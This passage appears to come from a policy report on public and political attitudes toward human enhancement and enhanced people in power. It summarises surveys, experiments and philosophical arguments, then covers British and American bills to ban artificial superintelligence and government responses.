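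Immordino and colleagues argue that people were worried about fairness and access rather than safety. Before reading the descriptions, half the sample said what they expected from enhancement in general. Of these, 45% thought it would mainly benefit the wealthy and widen social and economic gaps, while 27% thought it would be accessible to everyone. People who then read about productive technologies were more likely than those who read about cosmetic ones to say the technology would make it harder to move up in society and would be unfair if only people who could afford it benefited. They were not clearly more likely to say it would harm people.

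This explains why the concern didn't turn into support for regulation. The regulation scale covered safety standards, consent, trials and monitoring, none of which makes a memory implant cheaper. A parent who fears that only rich children will get one has no reason to ask for longer clinical trials, which could raise the price.

The researchers also varied who would gain from an enhancing memory implant. Concern about moving up in society was higher than for cosmetic technologies when the implant helped workers in general or those with college-level skills, but not when it mainly helped workers with high-school-level skills. But whichever group benefited, people wanted less regulation of the implant than of cosmetic technologies, by 1.1 to 1.2 points.

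Concern about unfair access doesn't fully explain how much regulation people wanted, though. Medical technologies raised almost as much of this concern as productive ones did, but people wanted slightly more regulation of them than of cosmetic technologies. Something else must explain why people were more relaxed about memory implants than about treatments for wrinkles. They may see better concentration as similar to education or coffee, and changes to the immune system as medicine that needs testing, but the experiment can't confirm this.

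Immordino and colleagues also conclude that people would rather subsidize productivity enhancement than tax it, but their estimates support this only in comparison with cosmetic technologies. On a scale where 5 is neutral, estimated support for subsidizing a memory implant that restores normal ability was 4.7, and support for taxing its users was 4.8. For an implant that raises memory above normal, the figures were 4.4 and 4.8. Support for both policies was below neutral, so a government that promised free memory implants for everyone couldn't count on much enthusiasm.

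### Treatment and enhancement in other countries

Most of the detailed evidence is American, but Pew has asked a related question elsewhere. In late 2019 and early 2020, it surveyed people in 20 countries and territories, including Japan and Malaysia, about changing a baby's genes. A median of 70% across these places said this was appropriate for treating a serious disease the baby would have at birth, and 60% said the same about reducing the risk of a serious disease later in life. Only 14% thought it was appropriate for making the baby more intelligent. India was an exception, with 64% accepting that use.

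In surveys on gene editing, people commonly prefer treatment to enhancement, as Immordino and colleagues note in their review of earlier work. Support also varies with religiosity, knowledge, and trust in scientists and regulators. India's result is a reason not to assume that American or European limits apply everywhere. If one large country allowed parents to select for intelligence, others might face pressure to follow, whatever their own voters preferred.

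Pew's survey found a 56-point gap between treating disease and raising intelligence, while an enhancing purpose reduced adoption by only 5.5 points in the American experiment. One reason is that Pew's respondents judged several uses and could compare them, whereas each person in the experiment saw only one. Pew's examples also differed more, since a baby with a serious disease is a much stronger case for intervention than an adult with aging skin, and a baby can't consent to becoming more intelligent.

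A public debate would be more like Pew's survey in this respect, because politicians and journalists would repeatedly contrast medical uses with enhancing ones. The line between treatment and enhancement could therefore matter more in politics than the 5.5 points suggest.

### Seven in ten or one in twenty

Several differences between AIMS and the American experiment could have contributed to the gap between 71% and 6%. The agree-disagree format, a common explanation, can account for only a small part of it. In the AIMS supplement, people's tendency to agree with statements added about 4 points to support for regulation that slows AI. It might add more on a less familiar subject, and 71% of the people in the experiment knew little or nothing about enhancement technologies. Subtracting even 15 points would still leave support for a ban above half.

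The number of options probably matters much more. AIMS respondents could support or oppose a ban, while respondents in the experiment could choose strict regulation instead. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, support for a ban on more powerful AI fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative was guardrails rather than no regulation. If support for a ban on enhanced humans fell by the same proportion, it would drop from 71% to about 24%.

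Judging roughly from the experiment's results, the answer options can probably explain much of the gap, but not all of it. If everyone who chose strict regulation or prohibition would support a ban when the only alternative was to oppose it, support would be about 50%. To reach 71%, about two-thirds of those who chose moderate regulation would also have to support the ban, even though they had chosen rules that were "not overly restrictive". Fewer would need to if many AIMS respondents had no opinion, because the 71% excludes them.

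Another likely cause is that "AI-enhanced humans" is an abstract phrase, while the experiment described specific cases. The phrase names a kind of being, mentions no benefit and includes a technology that many people fear. The experiment's descriptions named a benefit that ordinary people might want, and none involved AI. Including treatments for illness doesn't explain the low support for prohibition, since changing the purpose from restoring to enhancing raised that support by only 0.7 points, which could have been chance. Support for prohibition was lower for memory and concentration, the uses closest to an "AI-enhanced human", than for cosmetic uses.

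Just before the question about banning the technology, participants said whether they would use it. Those who said yes would have looked inconsistent if they then supported a ban. But even if none of them did, the rate of support among everyone else would be only about 13%. The question order may have lowered support for a ban a little, but it can't explain most of the gap.

A single experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could randomly assign 4,000 people to one of eight questionnaires, formed from three choices:

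- The subject would be either "AI-enhanced humans" with no definition or a full description of a memory implant that uses AI.
- Respondents would either agree or disagree with a ban, or choose from five policies ranging from no rules to prohibition.
- A question about whether they would use the technology themselves would come either before or after the policy question.

Each comparison would have 2,000 people in each group and a margin of error of about 3 points. If most people still supported a ban on the memory implant when they could only agree or disagree, the main cause would be the lack of other options. If few did, the main cause would be the vague phrase. Another version, with the statement reversed to say that the technology should be legal, would directly measure people's tendency to agree with statements on this subject.

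For now, each figure is most useful for predicting reactions to proposals that resemble its question. A bill to license memory implants would resemble the 2025 experiment, because voters would hear about a particular device, its benefits and its safety rules. A campaign for a treaty against "enhanced humans" would be closer to AIMS, at least until opponents offered an alternative.

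## Evidence on how people see enhanced humans in positions of power

No published survey appears to include a direct question about whether enhanced humans should govern, hold office or have extra votes. The available evidence is indirect and comes from focus groups on enhancement, experiments on how people judge enhanced people, and polls on related subjects such as very long lives and rule by experts.

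Several surveys come close to this topic, but they asked about enhancement itself rather than enhanced people's authority over others. The AIMS statement about "AI-enhanced humans" was about whether anyone should develop them. Immordino and colleagues asked about adoption, regulation, taxes, harm, social mobility and fairness. Hendriks (2024), in *The US public perspective on what should influence neuroenhancement policies*, used a discrete choice experiment, which is similar to a conjoint experiment, to study whether institutions such as universities should allow people to improve their thinking with drugs or devices.

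One poll did mention political power. According to CBN's *Would You Microchip Your Brain?*, John Zogby Strategies asked likely voters whether a brain microchip would be the next level of human evolution, or whether they worried that it would "bring humanity under totalitarian control". A large majority were worried. But the question had no option for voters who thought chips would be useful and somewhat risky. The worry it described also seems to be that someone would control the people who have chips, rather than that those people would rule everyone else.

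### Fears of "superhumans" in Pew's focus groups

The fullest record of ordinary people talking about the power of enhanced humans comes from six focus groups that Pew held with 47 people in five parts of the United States in January and February 2016. *American Voices on Ways Human Enhancement Could Shape Our Future* (Rainie, Hefferon and colleagues, 2016) describes the discussions. The members of each group had something in common, such as being young and religiously unaffiliated. They discussed the three technologies from Pew's 2016 survey: gene editing, brain chips and synthetic blood.

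Many participants feared that in the wrong hands enhancement technologies could create "superhumans" who might impose their will on others. One said that enhanced people "could probably get away with anything and nobody could stop [them]". That remark was about synthetic blood, so the speaker was probably thinking of physical strength, which is of little use in running a modern state. A 40-year-old man in Phoenix raised a concern more relevant to political power when he described the arrogance of going from "normal Dave" to the smartest person in the room.

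Others expected enhancement to give rich people even more power. Several argued that wealthy families would have the best immune systems, survive longer and be more productive. A woman in Phoenix asked whether promotions at work would go to people who could afford an implant. This could happen without anyone becoming superhuman, because someone who is rarely ill and remembers every name has an advantage in most careers, including politics.

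A woman near Boston said that much social change happens because older generations die out, and asked what would happen if people lived so long that five generations were alive at once. Her worry would apply even to officeholders who lived longer without becoming any smarter, such as a judge with a lifetime appointment who could sit for 80 years.

Participants also feared that other people would control enhanced humans. They mentioned chip makers, criminals and hackers who might get into people's brains. An enhanced president could therefore seem dangerous because of her own abilities or because someone else might be controlling her. The two fears call for different safeguards, since limits on a president's powers would do little to secure her implant.

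A 25-year-old man in Phoenix wanted a governing body that would license enhancements and could deactivate one "if you do something stupid with it". For a private citizen, this would resemble losing a driving license, but whoever controlled a minister's enhancement could threaten to make her less intelligent just before a vote. Participants disagreed about who should oversee enhancements. Some distrusted the government and preferred medical experts, while others suggested an agency like the Food and Drug Administration or a board with members from several groups.

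Some participants were not alarmed. Participants in one Atlanta group compared enhancements to eyeglasses and vitamins. A woman near Boston pointed out that some people are already faster and stronger than others, and said "we're already living in that world". A man in Baltimore said that putting the same chip in a janitor and a chief executive wouldn't give the janitor the executive's knowledge.

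These discussions show which hopes and fears come readily to people, but not how common those views are. Pew chose the groups for variety, and the moderators didn't press anyone to agree. The discussions were also about enhancement in daily life, so nobody had to weigh a fear of superhumans against the possible benefits of a more capable government.

### Cold, less competent and less human

Experiments on stereotypes suggest that people expect others to dislike enhanced humans, at least as an abstract group. *Disabled or Cyborg?* (Meyer and Asbrock, 2018) asked 314 people from Europe and the United States how people in their country see ten social groups. Participants rated each group from 1 to 5 on competence and on warmth, which includes being likable and good-natured. The table compares three of the groups with able-bodied people. Its first row can be calculated from the other published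 differences.

| Group | Warmth compared with able-bodied people | Competence compared with able-bodied people |
|---|---|---|
| People with physical disabilities | −0.1 | −1.3 |
| People with physical disabilities who use bionic prostheses | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Cyborgs | −1.3 | −0.6 |

Participants in a study by Meyer and Asbrock rated cyborgs as cold as homeless people and less competent than able-bodied people, although the researchers had predicted the opposite on competence. Meyer and Asbrock describe cyborgs as "competent-but cold" and therefore threatening, a stereotype that people usually apply to the rich. But cyborgs' competence ratings were high only compared with those of people with disabilities. *Embodied Digital Technologies*, a later paper, cites the study as showing that people see cyborgs as more competent than other humans, which the figures contradict.

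Voters who see enhanced people as cold but brilliant might fear being ruled by them, while voters who see them as cold and slightly inept would have less reason to fear them but also little reason to elect them.

The word "cyborg" accounted for part of the low warmth ratings. The definition participants read included people whose devices restore a lost function, so someone with a bionic hand could belong to either of the last two groups in the table, yet the two groups' warmth ratings differed by almost 1.4 points. The label can't be the whole explanation, because able-bodied people who chose to enhance themselves with implants were also rated less favorably than other able-bodied people.

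A second experiment asked 87 people for their own views of particular individuals. They saw photographs of men with disabilities who used simple, more advanced or highly advanced devices. The highly advanced devices were described as giving the user abilities beyond those of an average able-bodied person. Men with these devices were rated 3.98 for warmth, compared with 3.90 for men with simple devices. Their competence rating was 4.29, compared with 3.92, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

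With about 30 people per version, the second experiment could easily have missed a small loss of warmth, but not a drop of 1.3 points. The men's disabilities may have earned them sympathy that a healthy person with a memory chip wouldn't get. Still, as in the surveys on banning enhancement, people reacted worse to an abstract category than to a described case, and voters in an election judge a particular person whose face and history they know.

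The purpose of an enhancement also affects how human its user seems. In *Human or Robot?*, Castelo, Schmitt and Sarvary (2019) studied products that raise mental ability. Participants dehumanized people who used them to go beyond normal levels, but not people who used them to restore lost abilities. Dehumanizing meant denying people emotions and likening them to robots. In a second study, emphasizing users' desire to help others protected them from this reaction, and an online advertising campaign supported the same approach.

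An enhanced candidate could use this finding by presenting an implant as a way to serve constituents better. This might work less well than in the experiments, because a rival would tell voters that the candidate was lying about why they got it. Advertisers rarely face that accusation about the people who use their products. Voters who doubt that politicians want to help others may also find it hard to believe that the implant is meant to help constituents.

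### Enhanced professionals

Doctors are more like politicians than shoppers are, because other people depend on their judgment. *Served by a cyborg*, by Hess, Mende and colleagues, reports three studies on how customers respond to employees whose technology gives them abilities beyond natural limits. MSI's *How Will Consumers Respond to Cyborg Service?* gives exoskeletons and augmented reality glasses as examples. When customers have a lot at stake, as in healthcare, the technology may make employees seem less human, less warm and even less competent, and so reduce customers' satisfaction and loyalty.

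Workers can take off exoskeletons and glasses, so these may provoke less unease than a permanent implant. If people still see the wearers as less competent, an enhanced politician couldn't assume that voters would credit her, rather than the device, for her extra abilities.

Sattler, Cecchini and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Public Perspectives in Germany Towards Illegal Stimulant Use for Neurocognitive Enhancement*, used a vignette experiment to study reactions to doctors who take illegal stimulants to perform better. They tested a model in which moral judgment depends on the person's character and intentions, the act itself, and its consequences. Respondents considered the drug use morally problematic, and this judgment made them less willing to accept the doctor's services. How much the drug use counted against the doctor depended on the doctor's character and intentions and on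 the consequences.

Because the stimulants were illegal, some respondents may have objected mainly to the lawbreaking. A legal memory implant would remove that objection. But the moral disapproval that leads people to refuse a service could also lead them to vote against a politician because of how she became more capable, regardless of how well she governs.

### Effort and unequal access

In a survey on neuroenhancement in education and work, *Bottom Up Ethics* reports strong agreement that people's achievements should come from their own efforts instead of technological aids, and that public authorities should control the technology. About half strongly held that the desire to overcome our limitations is part of being human, and the same proportion said people should be content with their abilities and not use artificial means to improve performance. All these questions used an agree-disagree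 format, which probably inflates agreement somewhat.

*Attitudes toward pharmacological cognitive enhancement* (Schelle, Faulmüller and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 40 studies of public attitudes to drugs that improve thinking. The most common concerns were medical safety, coercion and fairness. All three would take a different form in politics. A minister who takes a drug to sharpen her memory directly risks only her own health, but if enhanced politicians kept winning elections, their rivals would feel pressure to take the same drugs.

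It isn't clear how the belief in effort would apply to elections. In an exam, a student who uses a drug may take a place from someone who worked harder. But voters choose a mayor partly for what the mayor can do for them, and they already elect people with inherited talents and expensive educations. They might think an enhanced candidate hadn't earned the office and still want a capable person in charge of the budget.

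Concern about unequal access is widespread but moderate. Immordino and colleagues measured agreement on scales from 0 to 10. Agreement averaged 5.8 that it would be unfair if only people who could pay benefited from the technology described, and 4.8 that the technology would make upward mobility harder. When respondents picked their concerns from a list, 22% of people who would use the technology and 22% of those who would never use it chose inequality. More people in both groups objected to playing God or crossing religious boundaries, at 28% of the first group and 48% of the second.

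A public program that gave everyone access to implants might therefore reduce one objection to enhanced politicians among both supporters and opponents. It would do little to persuade people who object on religious grounds.

### Making leaders more moral

Technology might change a leader's moral behavior as well as their intelligence. Moral enhancement is the use of drugs, brain stimulation or similar methods to make people behave better, for instance by increasing their empathy. BioEdge (2025) describes a proposal to make it mandatory for police and politicians, on the grounds that the public already holds both to a higher standard. The methods include electrical brain stimulation and supplements of lithium and omega-3.

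This plan would require by law that everyone in government be enhanced, but the enhancement is supposed to make them safer for everyone else. That answers part of the fear of superhumans. The plan also brings back the problem of the off switch, because somebody would have to decide which moral views count as an improvement, and a governing party could, for example, define disloyalty as a lack of empathy.

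Specker, Schermer and Reiner (2017), in *Public Attitudes Towards Moral Enhancement*, tested reactions to a milder case. Americans read about a child who bullied another student and was offered a program to increase empathy, either a daily pill or a video game. The pill troubled them more, and most of them opposed moral enhancement by drugs but were open to other means. The researchers also asked about making the program compulsory for wider and wider groups.

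Children who bully aren't a close match for ministers, who are adults and choose to seek office. The only principle the focus groups broadly shared was that nobody should be forced to accept an enhancement, but their examples were employees, students and whole communities rather than politicians. Some people who oppose compulsory pills for schoolchildren might support them for members of Congress.

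### Very long lives and rule by experts

People similarly support access to life extension but doubt that it will be equal. In Pew's *Living to 120 and Beyond* (2013), a survey of about 2,000 US adults, 79% said everyone should be able to get treatments that let people live decades longer, but 66% expected that only wealthy people would have access. Just over half (51%) thought the treatments would be bad for society. These answers suggest that most people would expect a long-lived ruling class to be rich, though they don't measure fear of such a class.

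In a 2023 Pew survey, 87% of Americans favored limiting the number of terms members of Congress can serve, and 79% favored maximum ages for elected officials in Washington. People presumably support age limits partly because they worry about failing health, and life extension might remove that worry. Term limits more directly address the problem the woman near Boston raised, and they would need no change if officials lived to 150.

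Polls on rule by experts suggest that many people accept authority based on superior knowledge. In Pew's 2023 survey of 24 countries, a median of 58% thought it would be good for experts, rather than elected officials, to make decisions according to what they think is best for the country. A median of only 26% said the same about a strong leader who could act without interference from parliament or the courts. But "experts" is a flattering word, and respondents were probably thinking of ordinary people with years of study. In König's German survey, people who wanted experts in charge were no more willing than others to let AI decide. Their support might not extend to experts with brain implants either.

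### Three arguments about equality and power

Philosophers have argued in more detail about what the focus groups touched on. Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist, made the best-known case that enhancement threatens equality in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002). His argument has roughly four steps:

1. People have equal rights because they share a human essence that matters more than differences in skin color, beauty or intelligence.
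2. That essence depends on the natural traits of the species, including reason, moral choice and a characteristic range of emotions.
3. Biotechnology could change those traits in some people and leave others as they are.
4. The two groups would then lack the shared basis for equal rights, and the enhanced could claim more.

Surveys can show whether people behave as though the first premise were true, but not whether it is true, because it is about what justifies rights. The study by Castelo and colleagues offers some evidence that people do behave this way, since participants treated enhanced people as less human. But unenhanced people looked down on the enhanced, so the first people to lose equal treatment might be a small enhanced minority, which is almost the reverse of the danger Fukuyama describes. The study also tested only whether people deny that the enhanced have feelings, which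 is different from denying them a vote.

The second premise is harder to defend for small changes. A drug that improves memory by a tenth leaves a person's reason and emotions largely unchanged. The participants who compared implants to eyeglasses in effect rejected the idea that changing one ability changes human nature.

The philosopher Daniel Wikler asked a more uncomfortable question in *Paternalism in the Age of Cognitive Enhancement* (2009). Societies restrict the liberties of some adults with severe intellectual disabilities, for example by appointing guardians to manage their money. Wikler asked whether greatly superior minds could justly do the same to everyone else. The argument runs as follows:

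1. It can be just to restrict people's liberties for their own good if they lack the mental ability to manage their affairs.
2. How much ability they need depends on how difficult their society makes ordinary life.
3. A society run by and for enhanced people could make ordinary life much more difficult.
4. Unenhanced people might then lack the ability to manage their affairs.
5. Restricting their liberties could be just for the same reason that guardianship is just now.

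Suppose a standard employment contract ran to 900 pages and both sides were expected to remember all of it. A person of today's average intelligence would sign away rights without noticing. A guardian could prevent that, but so could a law requiring short contracts. The argument therefore depends mostly on its third premise, and a society could avoid the conclusion by keeping ordinary life manageable, without disputing any claim about intelligence.

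Survey evidence is mainly relevant to whether the public would accept guardianship by enhanced people. Focus group participants insisted on individual choice, which suggests that most people would reject it. The polls on rule by experts are only weak evidence that people would accept it, because letting experts set interest rates for everyone is very different from letting them decide whether a particular healthy adult may marry or sell a house.

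The philosopher Allen Buchanan answered the worry about unequal status in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009). He argued that people have equal moral status because they have, roughly, the ability to understand reasons and act on them. On his account, anyone with enough of this ability is a person with full moral status, and having more doesn't raise that status. Today's best reasoners, for example, don't have stronger claims to life or liberty than people who are merely competent. Enhancing some people would therefore not raise their moral status or lower anyone else's.

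If Buchanan is right, Fukuyama's fourth step fails, because a shared capacity for reasoning can support equal rights even when human nature varies. Wikler's argument is harder to dismiss this way, because a person under guardianship can have equal moral status and still lose control of her bank account. Even if Buchanan is right, enhanced people could still wrongly believe that they matter more, which the man in Phoenix seemed to expect of "normal Dave".

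The participants who said that some people are already stronger or smarter than others came close to Buchanan's view. Nobody has measured how common that view is. A pollster could ask whether a person with ten times the normal memory should have the same vote, the same legal protection and the same right to refuse medical treatment as everyone else. Asking about each right separately would matter, because someone could insist on equal protection and still favor extra votes for very capable people.

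### An experiment with enhanced candidates

A conjoint experiment could supply most of the missing evidence. Voters would choose between two candidates for a powerful office, such as governor, whose features vary at random:

- Memory and reasoning would be ordinary, exceptional since childhood, or exceptional because of an implant.
- The candidate would have average wealth or be very rich.
- Candidates with implants would have bought them at a price few can afford, won them in a public lottery, or received them through a free program open to every adult.
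- The winner would serve a fixed six-year term, or voters could remove the winner at any time.

Candidates' party and experience would vary too. Otherwise respondents might guess that candidates with implants belong to a particular party, and their answers would partly reflect their feelings about that party.

The candidate with exceptional natural ability is the most important part of the design, because it lets us separate voters' reaction to the implant from their reaction to exceptional ability. Suppose candidates with ordinary ability win 50% of the time, those with exceptional natural ability 56%, and those with implants 44%. Comparing only ordinary and implanted candidates would show a 6-point penalty. Comparing the two kinds of exceptional candidate would show that the penalty for gaining the ability through an implant is 12 points.

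If 2,000 respondents each judged five pairs, they would judge 20,000 candidate descriptions, with about 6,700 for each kind of ability. The margin of error would be about 1.7 points for a difference between two kinds of ability, about 2.9 points for a difference between two ways of getting an implant, and about 3.4 points for a test of whether the power to remove the winner changes the implant penalty. The real margins would be a little wider because each person makes several choices.

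The table shows what the main patterns would mean.

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Naturally gifted and implanted candidates both lose to ordinary ones by the same amount | Voters distrust greatly superior ability, whatever its source |
| Implanted candidates do worse than naturally gifted ones under every condition | Voters object to altering people, as Fukuyama's argument would lead one to expect |
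| Implanted candidates do worse only if they bought the implant | Voters object to unequal access |
| Implanted candidates do worse only with a fixed term | Voters fear power that they can't take back |
| Implanted and naturally gifted candidates both beat ordinary ones by the same amount | Voters want ability and don't mind where it comes from |
| Ability makes no difference to the choice | Voters don't care about it, or didn't take in the description |

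Mixed results are more likely than any of these pure cases, and wealth could complicate them. If very rich candidates lose support whether or not they have implants, a penalty for buying one might be ordinary dislike of the rich. The lottery would help here because it gives everyone the same chance. If voters accept an implant from a free program but not from a lottery, they probably object to a few people having the advantage at all.

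Respondents should also say whether the law should allow each candidate to run. Many people would never vote for a candidate of the other party but don't want to ban that party, and they may feel the same about enhanced candidates. If enhancement greatly reduced a candidate's chance of being chosen but few respondents supported a ban, enhanced people could legally hold office but would struggle to win it.

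A single governor with a good memory is very different from a ruling class of superior minds, so a second experiment could describe parliaments in which none, a tenth or most of the members have implants. The implants would bring either a modest improvement or abilities far outside the human range, and some parliaments would also give enhanced citizens extra votes. If support fell only when enhanced members became the majority, people would mainly be worried about losing control. If support fell as soon as any members were enhanced, a quota or cap on their number wouldn't satisfy people.

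## What politicians say and do about superintelligence and enhancement

Some politicians in Britain and the United States now want to ban superintelligence, but neither government supports a ban. Legislators' rules on human enhancement mostly cover embryos, medical safety and privacy, and none of the main laws deals with enhanced people holding political power.

Confidential surveys are the best guide to what politicians as a group think, but few exist and they are old. Bills and open letters show what particular politicians will defend in public. Campaigners' records of their meetings show how the politicians who agreed to meet them respond to lobbying.

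### Surveys of officials

The main surveys date from 2022 and 2023. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed elected officials from American counties, towns and townships about AI. CivicPulse, a nonprofit that surveys officials, drew random samples from places with more than 1,000 residents. In spring 2022, 524 officials completed the survey, and 504 did a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two waves.

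The share who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, which halved the gap between the parties to 16 points. Sampling error can't explain the overall rise, because the margin of error on the change is about 6 points. The agree-disagree wording can't explain it either, because it was the same both times. ChatGPT is the most likely cause, although Hatz and colleagues can't rule out other events of that year.

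Officials from the two parties expected similar harms from AI but disagreed more about what government should do. Warning Republican officials about these harms might therefore not be enough to win their support for a new federal agency.

Across both waves, 52% of these officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 30% felt well enough informed. Politicians, like other survey respondents, can give answers that don't reflect settled opinions, and some of the support for regulation in 2023 may have been a quick reaction to the news.

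British MPs were no more confident. For Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), YouGov questioned 108 MPs in May 2023. It found that 44% were optimistic about AI, but only 23% felt they understood what it would mean for citizens and society. The usual formula gives 108 people a margin of error of 9.4 points. Because they were a sixth of the House of Commons, a correction for small populations reduces it slightly:

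$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{108}}\times\sqrt{\frac{650-108}{650-1}}\approx 0.086$$

The margin of error is then about 8.6 points, if the MPs who answered were like those who didn't. The July 2024 election replaced about half the House, so the poll is weak evidence of what the MPs now considering a ban think.

Neither survey's published results cover superintelligence. No later survey appears to have asked a representative sample of national legislators, or their staff, whether anyone should build it. Voters' answers are a poor guide to politicians' views, because the social groups that most politicians come from gave safety less weight than other people did in the seven-country experiment.

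### The British bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation" of the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. More than a year later the government had not introduced a bill, as LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) pointed out. In November 2025, Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government that the possible development of superintelligence "must be taken seriously", but that existing rules already covered AI. In a House of Lords exchange recorded by Westminster Brief, a minister said that people still debated whether superintelligence was achievable, and that the AI Security Institute would help identify pathways toward it.

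Some backbenchers wanted stronger action. In a Lords debate on January 8, 2026, the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax called the arrival of superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity" (Hansard, 2026). In March, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let ministers shut down data centers or AI systems in an emergency. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, the proposal could have put the first definition of superintelligence into law.

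On September 8, Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which would prohibit developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in Britain. ControlAI, the nonprofit that commissioned the YouGov poll on smarter-than-human AI, wrote the bill with help from a parliamentary lawyer, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The details below come from ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft that may differ in places from the text Sobel introduced.

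The draft defines superintelligence as any AI system that can seriously damage national security because it is able to overpower, evade or subvert the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police. A system that was better at chemistry than any living chemist would be legal if it lacked this ability. Any system with the ability would be illegal, even if it had never misbehaved.

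Under the draft, a person who developed superintelligence intentionally or recklessly could go to prison for life. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. The ban would also apply to the state, so it goes further than the American poll question, which was about whether companies should build superintelligence.

The draft would affect laboratories well before anyone built a superintelligent system. Companies would have to take precautions against improving their models at four "precursor" skills: cyberattacks, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other dangerous technology. It would also be a crime, with the same maximum penalties, to pursue AI that does a substantial part of AI research with material autonomy. A laboratory could still use AI agents if a person approved their goals and methods at each important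 stage, but it could not let them carry out a research program unsupervised, which is roughly what several companies want to do.

The bill has little chance of becoming law. Sobel introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a proposed law. Such bills rarely pass without government support, because the government controls most of Parliament's time. On the day Sobel introduced the bill, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers would not back it but were exploring narrower measures on national security risks.

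### The letter and the prime minister's answer

Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham supporting the bill. The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). They ranged from John McDonnell on Labour's left to the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith. They also asked Burnham to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

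This letter is stronger evidence of support for a ban than ControlAI's earlier campaign statement, because the signatories endorsed a specific bill. But they were about 5% of Parliament, which has 650 MPs and more than 700 peers. In YouGov's January 2025 poll, 60% of British adults supported outlawing smarter-than-human AI. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because YouGov asked everyone in its sample, whereas most members of Parliament have never had to say whether they support a ban.

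Burnham later took up part of the letter's request. On November 30, in a speech that the Prime Minister's Office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to use the G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial uses. A company could accept the principle of human control and still build superintelligence if it could show that the system was under human control, so the principle is not a ban. Burnham's position is closer to that of the Americans who would wait for proof of safety than to that of the Americans who said "never".

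### The American bill

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and unveiled the full bill on September 23. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

The bill's definition of superintelligence changed between the announcement and the later text. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary from the announcement, included AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The later text covers AI that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Both versions also cover AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment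 of humanity.

Both versions seem to leave open whose performance counts, which matters more than the change from "match" to "beat". Today's best models may already be close to illegal if the standard is an average adult, but the ban would apply much later if it is the best expert in each field. Superintelligence in the usual sense is further off still. A court or the new regulator would have to choose the standard, and that choice could decide whether the law stopped a future technology or shut down existing products.

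The bill would also immediately pause work on "advanced" AI, defined as systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more computing operations. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, would reach that total in 29 days. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, probably exceeded it. Many voters who supported this package in the September poll may have imagined that the pause would apply only to far more advanced systems and would not affect companies several years behind the leaders.

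The pause would end once a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had written clear rules. Developers would then need a charter from the department, and its approval before releasing a system. A president who disliked the department might refuse to staff it, which would keep the pause in place. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means a court dissolves them.

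Sanders is an independent from Vermont, and Casar, a Texas Democrat, chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Wu (2026) reported in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* that progressives want the party's potential presidential candidates to take up the issue. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and, in a personal capacity, an engineer at Google DeepMind. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, presents the pause as a way to hold companies to their earlier promises. OpenAI and Meta, for example, had said they would stop development if they could not make it safe.

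Some people who worry about superintelligence didn't support the bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Casar said that others, including people in the industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill directs the government to seek an agreement, but the pause wouldn't depend on reaching one.

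On the day Sanders and Casar announced their plan, a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would have a federal standards agency publish voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents safely, Common Dreams reported. The most popular option in the AI Policy Institute's June poll was compulsory safeguards without a ban, which is stronger than this bill but weaker than the Sanders bill.

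Cappelletti gave the ban "long odds" in a Republican Congress. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but President Trump could veto a ban, and most Democrats haven't committed to it.

### The Trump administration and China

At the United Nations in September 2026, Trump repeated his opposition to what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call. He also said he would rename AI "superintelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake. If other politicians copy him, pollsters will have a problem, because respondents who hear the word used for ordinary chatbots may be much less willing to support a ban on superintelligence.

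The Trump administration has still been willing to discuss limits with China. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. In its account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

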